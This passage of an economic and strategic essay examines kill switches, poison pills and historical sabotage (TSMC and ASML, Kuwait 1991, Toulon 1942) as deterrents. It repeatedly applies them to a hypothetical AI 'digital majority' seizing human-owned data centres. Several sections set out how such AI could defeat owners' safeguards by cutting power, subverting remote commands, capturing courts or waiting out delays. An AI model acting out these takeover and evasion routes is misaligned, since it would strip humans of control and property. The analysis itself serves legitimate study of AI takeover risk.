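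A digital majority might be easier to deter if it wants human-owned data centres for their computing power, because the owners can destroy most of what it wants. The owners can't do that if it wants control of the territory or wants humans out of the way.

### Who would press the button?

Many people in Taiwan didn't want the threat to destroy TSMC made on their behalf. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan* reports that Taiwan's defence minister said in 2023 that he would not tolerate an American attempt to destroy the company. Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump later chose for a senior Pentagon post, argued that the decision to destroy it shouldn't be left to Taiwan's government or military.

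Colby's position has some logic, since a third party doesn't live off the plants and so may be readier than the owner to destroy them. But the United States would suffer too. McKinney quotes Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, who put the damage to the world economy at two trillion dollars in the first year alone.

A third party that threatens to destroy someone else's property also gives the seizer a chance to divide it from the owner. In *Taiwan's risk in leaning on US exposed, mainland spokesman says* (Zhang, 2025), a Chinese government spokesman says some American politicians see TSMC as meat on a chopping block, to be destroyed if they can't have it. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that such talk could weaken Taiwan's will to resist. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant* argues that the plants give leverage only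 to China, which can threaten to wreck them unless Taiwan surrenders.

McKinney and Harris answered some of these critics in Taiwan News, noting that people horrified by the loss of the plants were also calling for a war between the United States and China, which would be worse for the Taiwanese. That is a fair reply, but it does less to show that Taiwanese leaders would carry out the threat once they had lost, when surrendering the plants might get them better treatment.

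### Disabling machines from the Netherlands

A less violent method became public in May 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely shut down TSMC's extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machines, which print the smallest circuits on chips. ASML is the only company that makes them. Each is about the size of a bus and costs more than €200 million, according to the version of the story in Bangkok Post, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. ASML had told Dutch officials about the shut-off, and the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion. The sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

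McKinney, who had defended the idea of self-destruction for two and a half years, welcomed the report. He argued that a remote command could disable all the machines almost simultaneously, with less risk of setting something off by accident. Involving ASML and the Dutch government would also make the threat more credible, because they don't face a Chinese occupation and so have less reason than a defeated Taiwanese government to bargain the machines away.

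But the third party has its own interests. ASML still sold other machines to China in 2024, and a Dutch government might fear retaliation. It might also wait for Washington's opinion while Chinese troops entered the plants.

The shut-off command also has to reach its target. McKinney notes that fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and that Chinese vessels had already cut the two cables serving Taiwan's outlying Matsu islands, supposedly by accident. If China cut all fifteen before an invasion and also attacked Taiwan's networks, the command might not get through. McKinney recommends satellite links as a backup, but considers OneWeb, the service Taiwan was acquiring, too easy to jam.

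With a missed-signal design, the machines might need a fresh authorisation from the Netherlands every week, so cutting the cables would eventually shut them down. But a long outage after an earthquake in Taiwan would also stop the world's most important chip plants. The published reports describe a shutdown command that someone must send, which is safer in peacetime but less reliable in war.

However, the machines already have something like a slow missed-signal switch, because they need constant servicing. Bangkok Post's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. China would have no signal to block, and ASML would only have to stop supplying them. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because an invasion would leave the factory unable to operate.

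The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that blowing up Taiwan's chip plants is unnecessary, since the United States could withhold the equipment and support they need. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that TSMC's plants are protected by their dependence on Dutch machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, none of which China would capture with the island. If TSMC could make advanced chips using only Taiwanese inputs, Pham and Scholten say, its plants would be a reason for China to invade.

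McKinney thinks a remote shut-off is too little to rely on. Chinese engineers would probably find a good enough way to run the plants eventually, as they have with older lithography machines, and an intact machine gives them much more to work with than a wrecked one. In the model, a remote shut-off has a high *d* in the first months, but *d* falls as the seizer learns to restart the machines, and a patient seizer will care mostly about the later years.

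Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, discuss an American suspicion, which ASML denies, that one EUV machine had reached China by June 2026. They argue that having a machine would speed up learning about its components but wouldn't provide the suppliers, maintenance skills and accumulated experience needed to run such machines competitively. This limits what a human-level seizer could do with the disabled machines. A digital majority that can do nearly all of an economy's engineering might overcome these obstacles much faster.

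### The position in late 2026

In late 2026, Pham and Scholten could still describe the shut-off only as reported. Public discussion had moved towards spreading chip production and restricting exports.

In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) reports that TSMC is investing about $250 billion in ten American plants, and worries that this will draw the United States into a war over Taiwan by giving it a bigger stake in the company. The American plants could also have the opposite effect. If the United States can make advanced chips at home, it loses less when the Taiwanese plants shut down, so it has less need to defend them and its threat to disable them is more believable.

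On 2 November 2026 Taiwan's economics ministry said it was studying limits on exports of advanced chips, including to mainland China. UDN's *台灣研議限制高階晶片輸陸* reports that the ministry presented this as a way to keep the island's "silicon shield" strong. Beijing replied that no blockade had ever held back China's development.

McKinney's 2024 article gives a reason to doubt the ministry's argument. A threat to cut off chips can deter China only while China is still buying them. Each peacetime restriction weakens the threat and pushes China to develop substitutes. If the substitutes fail, seizing TSMC becomes China's best route to advanced chips. Either way, Taiwan needs the threat to the plants themselves to be more credible than before. Restricting service could also backfire. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg*, a German article of November 2026, finds it plausible that banning ASML from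 servicing its older machines in China would lead Chinese firms to learn to maintain them.

### Seizures that don't trip the switch

An automatic switch can respond only to events that its designer thought of. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) imagine how China could take TSMC without an invasion. Chinese forces hold live-fire exercises around Taiwan for three months, and ships and aircraft have to stop in China for inspection. Insurers warn shippers away, and the island runs short of food and fuel. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese investors then offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island once the sale goes through.

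At the lower price, the controlling stake would cost about $153 billion instead of $357 billion. No soldier would enter a chip plant, so a switch triggered only by a confirmed invasion would do nothing. ASML would also have no obvious moment to send its command. Collins and Erickson think that some American allies might keep supplying the new owners because cutting them off would be so expensive.

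A broader trigger would catch more of these cases but could also fire by mistake. If the switch fires when no ships arrive for 30 days, the seizer can let one through on day 29. If the rule counts tonnage instead, a typhoon or a dock strike might set it off. Collins and Erickson suggest addressing the forced sale legally, by giving Taiwan's government a special share that lets it veto a change of control. The veto relies on human judgement, so it can handle an ambiguous case, but the government can be pressured into not using it.

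The digital majority in the opening case would have many such options. It runs the power grid, so it could ration electricity to human-owned data centres until the owners agreed to sell. It might also leave the humans as owners on paper while deciding what the machines computed. A switch that detects soldiers or robots at the gate would miss both. Owners could also set the charges to fire after a long loss of power or control, but then the majority could destroy the data centres by turning off the electricity, and blame the owners' switch.

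### Accidents and settlements

A switch that deters every seizure may still not be worth having, because it can go off by accident. Suppose a factory without a switch has a 0.5% chance of being seized each year, and a switch has a 1% chance of going off by accident each year. Installing the switch then doubles the owner's annual risk of losing the factory. Over 30 years, the chance of an accident is about 26%. Even if the annual accident rate were only 0.1%, 1,000 owners with switches would lose an average of one factory a year between them.

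A false alarm at an inhabited data centre could also kill digital minds, and digital minds might reasonably treat that as an attack. This risk gives the majority another reason to disarm owners in peacetime.

If the owner can't call off the destruction, the switch can destroy the property even after the two sides reach a deal. Suppose the owner agrees to sell the mill for 85. When the buyer's staff arrive, the switch identifies them as intruders and the mill explodes. The owner needs a way to turn the switch off that a seizer can't use by force.

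One solution is to make the switch take 60 days to turn off, so that a seizer that wants the mill this week gains nothing by capturing the owner. Another solution is to divide the code among seven people, so that any four can disarm the switch but three can't. If four of them live beyond the seizer's reach, it can't force them to cooperate. This might work for a company facing one hostile government. But a digital majority that controls the whole world can reach everyone who holds part of the code, and it can also wait 60 days.

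Giving the key to a third party avoids this problem but creates a new dependence on that party, which could sell the key, misuse it or refuse to act. Chip buyers already worry about this. Sharma's November 2026 newspaper column *'Kill switch'* describes remote shut-offs in chips as a threat to national sovereignty, though he knows of no well-documented case in which a chipmaker acknowledged disabling chips already in use over an export violation. Without such a precedent, a seizer also has little evidence that a manufacturer would act.

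A remote command is an especially poor choice against digital minds, because they may run the networks that carry it and may understand the software that receives it better than the people who wrote that software. Explosives with a simple mechanical trigger would be more dangerous to the people around them, but harder to defeat from a distance.

### A switch that binds the stronger side

An AI could also let humans hold a switch as a guarantee of its promises, which would ease Fearon's commitment problem. Rulers once gave hostages to back their treaties for much the same reason. The majority could let humans wire explosives to a computing centre it values and agree that they may destroy the centre if the majority seizes human property.

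In the steel mill example, the seizer gains 85 by taking an undefended mill instead of keeping the peace. If it sees an even chance that the switch would work and that the humans would use it, the computing centre must be worth at least 170 to remove the temptation. Because the majority already owns the centre, the switch lets a technologically inferior owner impose a punishment that it usually couldn't.

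The majority would accept this only if being trusted were worth the risk. With a 1% annual chance of an accident, it would lose 1.7 a year on average, and it would also have to worry that humans might use the switch for blackmail. An automatic trigger limited to a clear breach would reduce the blackmail problem, and the humans would not have to decide whether to retaliate after they had already lost. But defining a breach would again be difficult, and both sides would now have reasons to argue over the wording.

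The hostage's value may also change. Digital minds can copy themselves to other hardware, so the switch has to threaten something that takes a long time to rebuild, and the majority must not be able to build a spare in secret. A majority that accepts the arrangement while it is weak may later learn to disable the switch, or grow rich enough that losing the computing centre would matter little, and the humans would then lose the guarantee when they most needed it.

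## Poison pills and other takeover defences

The main reason to doubt that an owner would blow up a steel mill is that the owner would lose it too. A company's board can threaten an unwanted buyer with a poison pill, which would leave the other shareholders slightly better off if the board carried out the threat.

A hostile takeover is an attempt to buy control of a company against the wishes of its board of directors. The buyer, often called a raider, buys shares directly from the shareholders, either on the stock market or through a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares at a stated price. Some tender offers pressure shareholders to sell too cheaply. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co* (1985) describes one such offer. Mesa owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal and offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%. It planned to pay for the remaining shares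 with risky bonds. Unocal's bankers thought the shares were worth more than $60, but a shareholder who agreed with them might still sell at $54 for fear of ending up with the bonds.

Martin Lipton, a New York takeover lawyer, invented the poison pill, formally called a shareholder rights plan, in response to hostile takeover bids. If a buyer's stake passes a set size, usually 15%, every other shareholder can buy new shares at a large discount, which shrinks the buyer's stake.

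### How the dilution works

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and a raider holds 20 of them. When the raider crosses the threshold, each of the other 80 shares carries a right to buy two new shares for a total of $10, half the market price. The other shareholders pay $800 and receive 160 new shares.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 100 | 260 |
| Value of the company | $1,000 | $1,800 |
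| Value of one share | $10 | $6.92 |
| Raider's stake | 20%, worth $200 | 7.7%, worth $138 |
| Other shareholders' stake, less the $800 they paid in | $800 | $862 |

The raider loses $62 and the other shareholders gain $62. The company's factories are untouched, and it has $800 more in the bank.

This makes the threat easy to believe. Once the others use their rights, a shareholder who ignores the offer has one share worth $6.92, while one who pays the $10 has three shares worth $20.77, a net $10.77. Unlike the mill owner, who backed down when comparing a house worth 2 with nothing, these shareholders gain by carrying out the threat, so they don't need to be vengeful or bind themselves in advance. In the model of seizure, the pill leaves expected destruction (*x*) at zero and raises the cost of seizing (*K*).

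Mission Produce (2026), a Californian avocado distributor, adopted a typical pill in January 2026 after an investor had been building up a stake. If a buyer reaches 15%, its own rights become void and the other shareholders can buy shares at half the market price. Until someone reaches that trigger, the board can cancel all the rights for a cent each. Afterwards, as long as the buyer has less than 50%, the board can instead swap each remaining right for one free share. In the example, a swap would create 80 new shares and leave the raider with 11.1% of a company still worth $1,000. The raider would lose $89, more than in the discounted sale, although it would keep a larger percentage of the company.

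When a pill lets shareholders buy new shares at half price, the raider can lose at most half of the money it has invested, because issuing the new shares can't push the price below what buyers pay for them. A raider willing to lose $62 could therefore cross the threshold and keep buying, unless the board issued another set of rights.

### Defences that damage the company

Other defences make the company itself less attractive. Unocal's board announced that if Mesa got the shares it wanted, Unocal would buy the remaining 49% by issuing debt with a face value of $72 a share. Mesa would then have controlled a company with more than $6 billion of new debt. The directors had heard that the main effect would be less drilling for new oil.

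Most of this was still a transfer, since Unocal would owe the debt to its other shareholders. The damage would come from lost exploration and a higher risk of bankruptcy. But shareholders worried that if they offered their shares to Unocal, Mesa would fall short of its target and nobody would buy their shares. Unocal therefore agreed to buy 50 million shares whatever Mesa did, which meant taking on about $3.6 billion of debt. The board had to carry out a large part of its threat in advance to keep shareholders' support.

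A board can also sell the company's most valuable unit, its "crown jewel". In 1985 the cosmetics company Revlon gave its preferred buyer, Forstmann Little, an option to buy two divisions for $525 million, at least $100 million less than Revlon's own bankers thought they were worth. The option took effect if anyone else acquired 40% of Revlon. A rival that won control would have acquired Revlon without its best divisions, and the remaining shareholders would have shared the loss.

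In June 2003 Oracle made a hostile offer of $16 a share for PeopleSoft, a rival maker of business software. *Oracle v. PeopleSoft* (Millstone and Subramanian, 2007) recounts that PeopleSoft defended itself by promising customers two to five times their money back if Oracle bought the company and then reduced support for its products. *PeopleSoft CAP Could Cost Oracle $1.56B* (Boulton, 2004) reports that by March 2004 the refunds could have added $1.56 billion to the cost of Oracle's offer, which then stood at $9.4 billion.

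The Register's *Oracle chokes on PeopleSoft's poison pill* (2003) reported that Oracle had told a Delaware court it might have to abandon its bid if PeopleSoft signed more contracts with these refund guarantees. PeopleSoft replied that the guarantees would cost Oracle nothing if it kept its promise to support the software (eWeek carried both sides' arguments). PeopleSoft's argument had some merit, since customers had good reason to fear that a rival would drop the products, and a guarantee helped PeopleSoft go on selling them. But any refunds would have gone to customers, leaving less for PeopleSoft's shareholders and Oracle to divide. Although a board can quickly cancel a poison pill, PeopleSoft couldn't cancel the guarantees once customers had signed.

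The court heard two weeks of testimony in October 2004. *Oracle v. PeopleSoft Trial Closes* (Singer, 2004) reports that the judge, Leo Strine, gave no date for a ruling but said that Oracle should keep negotiating. In December PeopleSoft's board agreed to sell for $26.50 a share, two thirds more than the first offer. The refunds did not deter Oracle, and it's hard to say how much they added to the price, because PeopleSoft also had an ordinary pill and a US government antitrust suit had delayed Oracle for months.

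### What the courts allow

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have set most of the rules. In the Unocal case, the state's supreme court let the board exclude Mesa from the share purchase. It also set a test for later defences: a board must have reasonable grounds to see a threat, and its response must be reasonable in relation to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Delaware High Court Hands Unocal Major Victory in Mesa Fight* noted that the ruling did not let boards use "any Draconian means available".

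Six months later, the Delaware Supreme Court approved a pill in *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc* (1985). Household International, a financial and retail group, had adopted an early version that worked differently from the example. If a buyer merged with Household, Household's shareholders could buy $200 of the buyer's own stock for $100. This version was closer to punishment than denial, since it diluted something the buyer already had.

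The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission argued that the plan would deter virtually all hostile offers. The court disagreed and pointed to the financier James Goldsmith, who had just taken over the paper company Crown Zellerbach despite a similar pill. Goldsmith had bought a majority of the shares but did not merge the companies, so the right to buy his stock at half price never took effect. Boards soon closed this gap by also giving shareholders a discount on the target's own shares.

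The judges also noted that a bidder could get around Household's pill by making an offer that depended on the board cancelling the rights, or by staying just under the 20% trigger and asking shareholders to vote the directors out. They approved the plan partly because it "does not destroy the assets of the corporation" and did less harm than selling a prize asset or taking on debt. Another reason was their holding that the board could not arbitrarily refuse to withdraw it when a real offer arrived.

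The Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986) illustrates both points. Revlon's pill let shareholders other than the raider, Pantry Pride, sell their shares back to the company at a substantial premium. The court found that the pill had helped raise Pantry Pride's bids from $42 a share to $58. Once a sale became inevitable, however, the directors' job was to get the best price, like auctioneers. The court struck down Forstmann's cheap option because it ended the auction. The directors had ended it partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by holders of Revlon's debt.

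The Delaware Court of Chancery has also rejected a pill outright. In *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation* (2021), it blocked a plan with a trigger of only 5% as out of proportion to the threat. Williams, a pipeline company, had adopted the plan in March 2020, after its share price collapsed. The director who proposed it called pills "the nuclear weapon of corporate governance" at trial. The board wanted to keep out activist investors, though it knew of none who were planning anything.

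How long a board can hold out against a good offer is less clear. The Household decision left that limit largely undefined, and lawyers argued over it for the next 25 years, according to Wolfe, Shannon and Ashman in *Practical Lessons to Be Learned Concerning Poison Pills*. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, keep its pill against an all-cash offer of $70 a share from Air Products, which then gave up. Airgas's shareholders did well in the end, because another company later bought it for $143 a share, but the pill had still blocked a buyer that was ready to pay.

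### The buyer that triggered a pill on purpose

A poison pill works best if nobody ever triggers it, and for about 25 years nobody did in earnest. Then, in December 2008, Versata deliberately crossed the threshold of the pill adopted by its competitor Selectica, a small software company. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Low-Threshold Poison Pill to Protect NOLs* calls this the first time a pill diluted a buyer's stake.

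Selectica's main asset was a record of past losses that it could use to reduce future taxes. American tax law cancels most of that benefit if too many shares pass to large holders, so the board had set its poison pill to trigger at 4.99% ownership. The Delaware Supreme Court concluded that Versata, the buyer, wanted to damage the tax asset or use the threat of damage to extract business concessions. The pill was therefore a defence against a buyer's threat to destroy the asset.

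Selectica's board swapped the other shareholders' rights for new shares, which cut Versata's stake roughly in half, and then issued new rights in case Versata tried again. The courts upheld all of this in 2010, though the supreme court stressed that it was not approving 4.99% triggers in general (Brauerman, 2010, *Supreme Court Affirms Court of Chancery's Findings in Selectica*). One small company is thin evidence, but its board carried out its threat within weeks. Hitler's subordinates and the managers of German factories mostly disobeyed his orders to destroy property, but they had far more to lose from obeying than Selectica's board did from carrying out its threat.

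### Do pills stop takeovers?

*Poison or Placebo* (Comment and Schwert, 1995) found that pills and state anti-takeover laws had not systematically deterred takeovers in a large sample of American companies, even though 87% of exchange-listed firms had at least one of these protections. An earlier version of the study (Comment and Schwert, 1993) reports that shareholders of companies with pills received higher premiums over the market price, including when only successful bids were counted.

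Pills may not account for all of the higher premiums. Boards often adopt a pill because they expect a bid, and the board of an attractive company has more reason to expect one and a better chance of getting a high price.

A deeper problem with such studies, which Coates (1999) raises in *The Contestability of Corporate Control*, is that they wrongly assume that adopting a pill makes a company harder to take over. A board can adopt one within days of a bid, without shareholders' approval. Williams, for instance, kept an ordinary pill drafted and ready to adopt. A raider has to expect a pill from almost any target, so comparing companies that have one with companies that don't is a poor test of whether pills deter takeovers. Catan (2017), in *The Insignificance of Clear Day Poison Pills*, likewise concludes that having a pill in place before any bidder appears makes little difference. Baker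 (2021) finds little evidence that state anti-takeover laws mattered either, which fits the view that pills had already made them redundant.

These results show that buyers continued to buy companies, often at good prices, when nearly every target could use a pill. We can't tell from these results how many takeovers would happen if no board could use one.

In late October 2026 a group led by Trian, Nelson Peltz's investment firm, offered $7.35 a share for the part of the hamburger chain Wendy's that it didn't own. A committee of independent directors rejected the offer, and the board adopted a one-year pill with a 15% trigger, according to secwatch.observer's *Wendy's Rejects Trian-Led $7.35/Share Proposal, Adopts One-Year 15% Rights Plan* (2026). The pill exempts the 16.3% that Peltz and his partners already owned, but they could trigger it by buying more without the board's approval.

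The board said it wanted to secure a proper premium, though a board that really wanted to keep its seats would say the same. Bourgi reports in *Wendy's adopts poison pill to block Nelson Peltz's $1.4B takeover* that the shares were trading at around $8.40 by mid-November. Investors may have expected a better offer or believed in the management's recovery plan. A stock analyst quoted in the article thought Peltz would have to decide whether to raise the bid, and could also seek more board seats or back the chief executive's plan.

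### When the buyer controls the courts

A poison pill can dilute a raider's stake because shares are legal claims and the company can issue more of them. But a digital majority that has sent robots into a steel mill controls the whole mill, however many new shares the human owners issue to each other.

The pill therefore needs a court that will declare the raider's rights void and a raider that accepts the ruling. Owners are unlikely to have either if the digital majority runs the courts and wants the property. The majority could declare human-owned companies' pills illegal or ignore them. Courts might still enforce pills if digital minds owned companies too and relied on the same rules against one another, as Assadi's argument about property rights would suggest. But a united majority could write an exception for human shareholders. Either way, the humans' protection would depend on the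 majority's own interest in keeping the law, and that interest would protect the mill even without a pill. Owners who expect no help from courts need a defence that works without them, such as a dead-man switch.

Corporate raiders are also easier to deter because their profits are thin. Suppose the raider in the example could run the company better and make it worth $1,200. It paid $200 for its first 20 shares and expects to pay $12 each for the other 80, or $960. Its profit would be $40, so losing $62 to the pill would make the takeover unprofitable. A seizer that takes the same company by force pays the shareholders nothing and gains nearly the full $1,200, so a $62 loss would be too small to deter it, even if someone could make it pay.

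The trigger also depends on law. A pill with a clear threshold of 15% can stop a buyer that accumulates shares gradually, which a threat to blow up a mill does badly. But someone has to know who owns the shares to tell when a buyer has crossed the threshold. Victoria's Secret adopted a pill in May 2025 against an Australian investor with a stake of about 13%. The company said the investor's firm had bought shares for nearly three years without making filings that antitrust law required (Mistry, 2025, *Victoria's Secret adopts 'poison pill' after Australian billionaire's firm raises stake*). A digital majority that kept the share registers could hide its purchases much better.

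The board's power to withdraw a poison pill is the feature most likely to carry over to threats to destroy property. Human owners could appoint a few people to agree on a price and then disarm the explosives, which requires no judge. But a bidder in a takeover can remove a stubborn board by winning a shareholder vote. This protects shareholders from directors who only want to keep their jobs, but if digital minds held most of the shares, they could elect directors who would cancel the threat without getting anything in return. A seizer could also frighten or bribe the negotiators. Revlon's shareholders could go to court when their directors put their own safety first, but human owners under a hostile majority might not be able to.

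Some owners could imitate a poison pill by threatening to give property away. The owner of a secret chip design could arrange to send it to a rival group of digital minds if anyone seized the laboratory. That group might shelter the owner in return, which would give the owner a reason to carry out the threat. But if the digital majority acts as one, there is no rival group to receive the design, and an owner can't send away physical property such as a mill in the same way.

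The pill's more useful lesson is that a threat can raise the price a seizer will pay even if it doesn't deter an attack. A seizer that expects to lose 72% of the steel mill isn't deterred, but it would pay up to 87 for the intact mill and continued peace, which together are worth 110 to it. Without the explosives, attacking would net it 95, so it would pay no more than 15. An owner who is willing to sell can therefore use the explosives to get a much better price, provided that the seizer trusts the owner to disarm them after the sale and the owner trusts the seizer to pay. Announcing that the mill will blow up no matter what anyone offers gives up this advantage.

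## Seizers who strike before the property can be destroyed

A seizer that would pay up to 87 for the rigged steel mill could take it for less if it can disable the explosives first. Much of the owner's bargaining power therefore depends on *p*, the seizer's estimate of its chance of doing so.

To destroy the property before the seizer takes it, the owner has to notice the attack, decide to respond and send a signal to the charges, which then have to go off. The seizer needs to prevent only one of these steps. Its robots could arrive with a routine delivery, so that nobody notices them. It could also capture the owner while they are asleep, cut the wire to the charges (as China could cut Taiwan's cables) or flood the chambers that hold the explosives. With an automatic switch, the owner no longer has to decide, but the other steps are still necessary.

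If the seizer has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of the four links, the whole chain holds only 66% of the time, so *p* is 34%. The threat works only if *p* is below about 10%, which would require each link to hold more than 97% of the time. The owner can add a second alarm and a second wire, but a seizer that can get past one alarm can probably get past another of the same make.

The table shows what happens as *p* rises, for an owner who is certain to act and whose charges would ruin 95% of the mill. Peace is still worth 10 to the seizer. The last column gives what the owner would keep under the even split in Nash's rule.

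| Chance of pre-emption (*p*) | Expected destruction (*x*) | Seizer's net gain from attacking | Owner keeps in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0 | 55 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 9.5 | 50 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 24 | 43 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 47.5 | 31 |
| 75% | 0.24 | 71 | 19 |
| 100% | 0 | 95 | 7.5 |

The owner's bargaining position worsens only gradually as the explosives become less likely to survive an attack. If they have a 50% chance of surviving, the owner can still keep 31, compared with 7.5 without explosives.

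A seizer whose technology is improving can also wait. If *p* starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a year, the threat deters the seizer for two years and fails in the third.

### Oil wells in 1991 and 2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and its threats to blow up the captured oil wells were public knowledge within months. Iraqi troops placed charges on the wells in December. In January 1991 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen calculated that smoke from burning wells could cover half the Northern Hemisphere and cool the land beneath it by 5 to 10°C. The American-led coalition attacked despite the threat. Crutzen's estimate turned out to be far too pessimistic, so if anything the coalition had heard an exaggerated version of the danger.

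The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before it sent in ground troops, which gave the Iraqis plenty of time to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. They lit few at first and hundreds in late February, as the ground attack began. Estimates of the number of burning wells range from 605 to 732, and the sabotage damaged or destroyed about 85% of the wells in every major Kuwaiti field. Firefighters capped the last burning well in November.

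The threat didn't deter the coalition, and Iraq carried it out. The model would predict both. The coalition was fighting to get Iraq out of Kuwait, so it saw little benefit in leaving Iraq in place (*B* was negative), and no amount of burning oil could outweigh that. Iraq probably also wanted the smoke as cover from aircraft, so, like the Dutch at Balikpapan, it had a military reason to light the wells.

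Twelve years later the coalition invaded Iraq itself. CBS News' *Iraqi Oil Wells On Fire* describes fears before the war that Iraqis had rigged their own wells, to slow the attack and make the oil worthless to a new government. This risk didn't deter the coalition either, but it affected the plan of attack. According to Fox News' *Three Oil Fires Still Burning in Southern Iraq*, American and British planners made it a priority to secure the Rumaila field before the Iraqis could blow up its wells. *Rumaylah oil fields secured, preserved for Iraqi people* (McSweeney, 2003), a US Marine Corps report, lists the southern oil region among the first objectives of the war.

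NPR's *Teams Work to Douse Blazing Iraqi Oil Fields* (2003) counted nine fires among about 1,000 wells. Other early counts were similar. McSweeney reported seven wells on fire and two badly damaged, and CBS News quoted Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld as saying that about ten were damaged. These counts amount to roughly 1% of the wells, compared with 85% in Kuwait. The coalition also captured the main southern pipelines and an export terminal intact.

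American officers credited the speed of the attack with saving southern Iraq's oil fields. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Bush says Southern Iraqi oil fields secure*, Brigadier General Vincent Brooks says that the regime had intended to destroy the fields but the early attacks prevented it. Soldiers found explosives at captured export terminals, which fits his account.

But Brooks was describing his own side's success, and speed may not be the whole explanation. Oil & Gas Journal (2003) also reported that the Iraqis had lit the nine wells and booby-trapped others before coalition troops crossed the border. They had enough warning to light nine wells but didn't light the other 990. Perhaps the troops then arrived too quickly (a high *p*), or perhaps the men at the wells stalled, as German factory managers did in 1945 (a low *q*). The number of fires doesn't show which happened, but an owner would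 want to know, because a faster trigger would help in the first case and a more willing crew in the second.

### Toulon, November 1942

At Toulon, German forces launched a surprise attack to seize the French fleet, but the French scuttled it first. After France's defeat in 1940, the collaborationist Vichy government had kept a large fleet in the port. When the Allies landed in French North Africa on 8 November 1942, Hitler occupied the rest of France and ordered his forces to take the ships intact. The French admirals had orders to try to keep foreign troops off the ships by negotiation, and to scuttle the fleet if that failed. They had already prepared to scuttle it, officially in case the Allies landed.

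German troops entered Toulon at 4 a.m. on 27 November and nearly cut off the French command before it could act. They arrested one of the two admirals in his headquarters, but his chief of staff managed to call the arsenal. The main German force then got lost inside the arsenal and fell an hour behind schedule. When it reached the gates of the naval base, the sentries stalled by asking for paperwork. The tanks got through at 5:25, and the flagship immediately sent the order to scuttle.

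German troops boarded some ships before they sank but still could not save them. On the cruiser *Dupleix*, they closed the valves that were letting in the sea, so the captain lit the demolition charges with shortened fuses. On the *Jean de Vienne*, they disarmed the charges, but the open valves flooded the ship and it sank in dry dock. The French destroyed 77 vessels, including three battleships and seven cruisers. The Germans captured three disarmed destroyers, four badly damaged submarines and 39 small ships.

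The French destroyed their fleet, but the prospect of this had not deterred Germany, which had foreseen it and sent a naval detachment to prevent the scuttling. Hitler had little use for large warships and was satisfied once the Allies could no longer get them. An owner who threatened to destroy a data centre would have the same problem with a digital majority that wanted it mainly to stop humans from using it.

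The seizer attacked in all three cases, but a threat that worked would have left no battle to study, so these cases don't show that threats to destroy property rarely deter seizure.

### Disarming strikes on nuclear forces

Nuclear strategists have studied pre-emption for much longer than anyone has studied rigged factories. A nuclear power deters attack only if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making it harder for weapons to survive, because accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos and better sensors can find hidden weapons.

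Lieber and Press's Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. One warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 standing in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. Two warheads per silo would have left about two in 2017, if the misses were independent. Lieber and Press still think the strongest countries can keep their weapons safe, but they expect weaker countries to struggle to do so. An owner facing a digital majority is in the weaker country's position.

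Two surviving missiles could still destroy two cities, so a disarming strike has to be almost perfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build human-level AI, gives a formula for this. A first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize is worth more than

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *I* is the cost of striking and *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. The formula treats waiting as worth nothing. If *I* is 5, *D* is 1,000 and the strike has a 90% chance of success, the prize has to be worth at least 117.

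Blowing up a steel mill only denies it to the seizer, so *D* is zero. The same 90% chance then justifies an attack on any mill worth more than 5.6. Even if the seizer also gives up 10 in gains from peace, the threshold rises only to about 17.

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought that holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. Mill owners can't count on this, because a 10% chance of losing the mill reduces the seizer's expected gain by only 10% of the mill's value.

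In 2025 and 2026 several writers asked whether AI could make a disarming nuclear strike possible. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks it could by the mid-2030s, mainly by making military equipment cheaper. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The country with the missiles can afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI does most of the engineering and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, the defender gains the advantage. Pimpale expects the leading country to track submarines with radar satellites and underwater drones, and to use interceptors in space against any missiles that survive its strike. A country that lags behind could build more silos, but each might cost more than its rival would spend to counter it.

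Submarines also take decades to design, build and retire, so their builders have to guess what future sensors will be able to do. In a thought experiment published by OpenAI, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Sensors would then become good enough to detect the newest American submarines before the last of them was first deployed.

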